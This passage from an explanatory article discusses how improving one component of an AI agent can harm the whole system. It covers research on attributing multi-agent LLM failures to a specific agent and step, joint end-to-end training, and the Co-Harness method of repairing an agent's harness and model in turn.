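| Corrected transition model | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | Right | 0 |

The original transition model's pessimistic predictions had compensated for the error in the reward model. Correcting the reward model would make the agent choose the left route with either transition model, so repairing the reward model first is safer in this example. Ngo and colleagues present this as a possibility and did not test it.

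### Finding the component at fault

To repair the right component, developers need to know which one caused the failure, but when components are entangled, there may be no single answer. When corrected perception makes the paddle miss, a developer can restore the hits by retraining the controller or by putting the perception error back. The developer can call the controller faulty only after deciding what each component is supposed to do.

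In Nushi and colleagues' study, one caption described a blender sitting on a cake, although the photograph showed no blender. The detector had listed a blender with low confidence, the language model had written an implausible sentence about it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. As Kästner and colleagues point out, no component worked perfectly or made up for the others' mistakes, so it is hard to blame just one.

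When a system of several language-model agents fails, researchers can look for the cause in the written log of the agents' work. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 such systems, which answered questions that often required web research. For each failure, three experts identified the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. They spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

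The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. When it read the whole log at once, it named the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It found the exact step in only 14.2% with the best method, reading the log one step at a time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. For the longest logs, accuracy on the exact step was close to zero.

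Results for collections of failures were more useful. In the one system the researchers examined this way, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer might therefore learn which component to work on without knowing what went wrong in a particular case.

Stronger models alone did not solve the problem. According to *AgenTracer* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro found the exact step in no more than 10% of failures in the hand-built system and 30% in the automatically generated ones. One difficulty is that a step may look wrong only because it repeats an earlier mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tracing how errors pass from step to step and looking for loops in which agents make no progress. This raised the best accuracy for finding the exact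 step by 3.45 percentage points in the hand-built system and 4.40 in the others.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. In one failure, an agent retrieved a correct list of films, another miscounted because it overlooked a film on the list, and the final answer repeated the wrong count. DeFA correctly traced the error to the step that overlooked the film.

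| Method, using the model GLM-5.2 | Responsible agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

Both rows use the same model, so the improvement comes from the method. The simpler method usually found a step near the error, and DeFA was mainly better at finding the exact one. Deng and colleagues also used DeFA's diagnoses to improve agents' written instructions, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the instruction-writing system's own analysis.

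These figures measure agreement with experts' judgments of what a correction would have changed, not with results from repeated runs of the corrected system. The methods also need readable messages between components, so they could help with agents that communicate in a harness, but not with the layers of a policy network.

### Repairing components together

If the right repair for one component depends on the others, developers can train all the components together, end to end. Wu and colleagues note that this can resolve some self-defeating improvements but is often impractical. Another company may own one of the models, error signals can't pass through some components, and a component that serves several others may face conflicting demands.

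End-to-end training also doesn't ensure that each component is accurate. In the Pong example, let a be the perception error and b the controller's offset, so that the paddle is off by a + b. If training minimises (a + b)², then a = 2 and b = −2 gives zero loss, so training leaves both errors in place. If someone then corrects perception, a becomes 0 but b stays at −2. Training both components at the same rate from there leads to a = 1 and b = −1. The agent hits the ball again, but its perception is wrong by one pixel. Training perception on known ball positions as well would remove this error.

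Joint training also can't correct a weakness that the training games don't expose. KataGo's two networks train together, yet new attacks kept beating them after retraining. VISA-VIS reduced the errors in AlphaZero's outputs but didn't remove them.

*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes repairing a language-model agent's harness and model in turn. A language model reads the agent's failed attempts, decides whether the harness or the model was at fault, and suggests small changes to the harness. The system accepts a change only if it helps with the targeted failure and doesn't lower performance on a separate set of tasks. It then trains the model on successful attempts made with the improved harness and repeats the cycle.

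The researchers tested the method on two Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion weights. The models solved problems from three mathematics competitions using a Python interpreter.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Harness designed by people, no further training | 54.2% |
| Repaired harness, no further training | 58.5% |
| One round of harness repair and training | 73.5% |
| Two rounds | 78.9% |

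Most of the improvement came after the model was also trained. The study didn't include a model trained with the human-designed harness, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required repairing both the model and the harness.

The process needs a capable model to diagnose failures, enough failed attempts to learn from, and a lot of computing power for repeated training. In one demonstration, the system worked on the harness for over 200 hours and produced 22 versions. It fixed an initial crash and cut the time for an evaluation from 3.78 to 1.11 hours. Accuracy rose from 59.6% in the first complete evaluation to 63.3%, which is about one more problem in a 30-problem contest. The system also had to undo three late versions because their new instructions conflicted with the model's way of reasoning.

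Chen and colleagues warn that too many patches can overwhelm a weaker model, and that a patch may fix one fault while creating another. A model trained with a harness that makes up for its weaknesses may also come to depend on that harness, which they call "harness debt". They argue that their method reduces this risk, citing the rise in accuracy in each round. But the models used the interpreter in all of these tests, so measuring how dependent they had become would require a test in a different harness.

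### When a better component should help

Most improvements to components help, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In their system, perfect disparities raised the detectors' scores by 19 to 28 points, far more than most of the losses caused by the new network. Correcting any one of the three captioning components raised the share of satisfactory captions. In AlphaGo, small gains in the policy network's accuracy at predicting human moves greatly increased playing strength. None of these studies measured how often a repair makes a game agent worse, so they show that it can happen but not that it is common.

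Improving a component is most likely to help the agent if the component's measure gives weight to the errors that affect the agent's results. The new output should also preserve the information that later components need. If they could reconstruct the old output from the new one, the upstream error can't rise. For example, a vision component might add the ball's speed to everything it already outputs. The later components must still be retrained, with a suitable design and enough data to use the new information. For an agent that plans, the reward model must also be accurate for the outcomes that better planning makes reachable.

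Developers often can't check all of this in advance. They can test the whole agent before and after a repair, including in situations it already handled well, as Co-Harness does. But such a test reveals harm only in the situations it covers. With a paddle seven pixels tall, the Pong agent would still hit the ball after developers corrected its perception, and they wouldn't notice the controller's error until someone made the paddle smaller.
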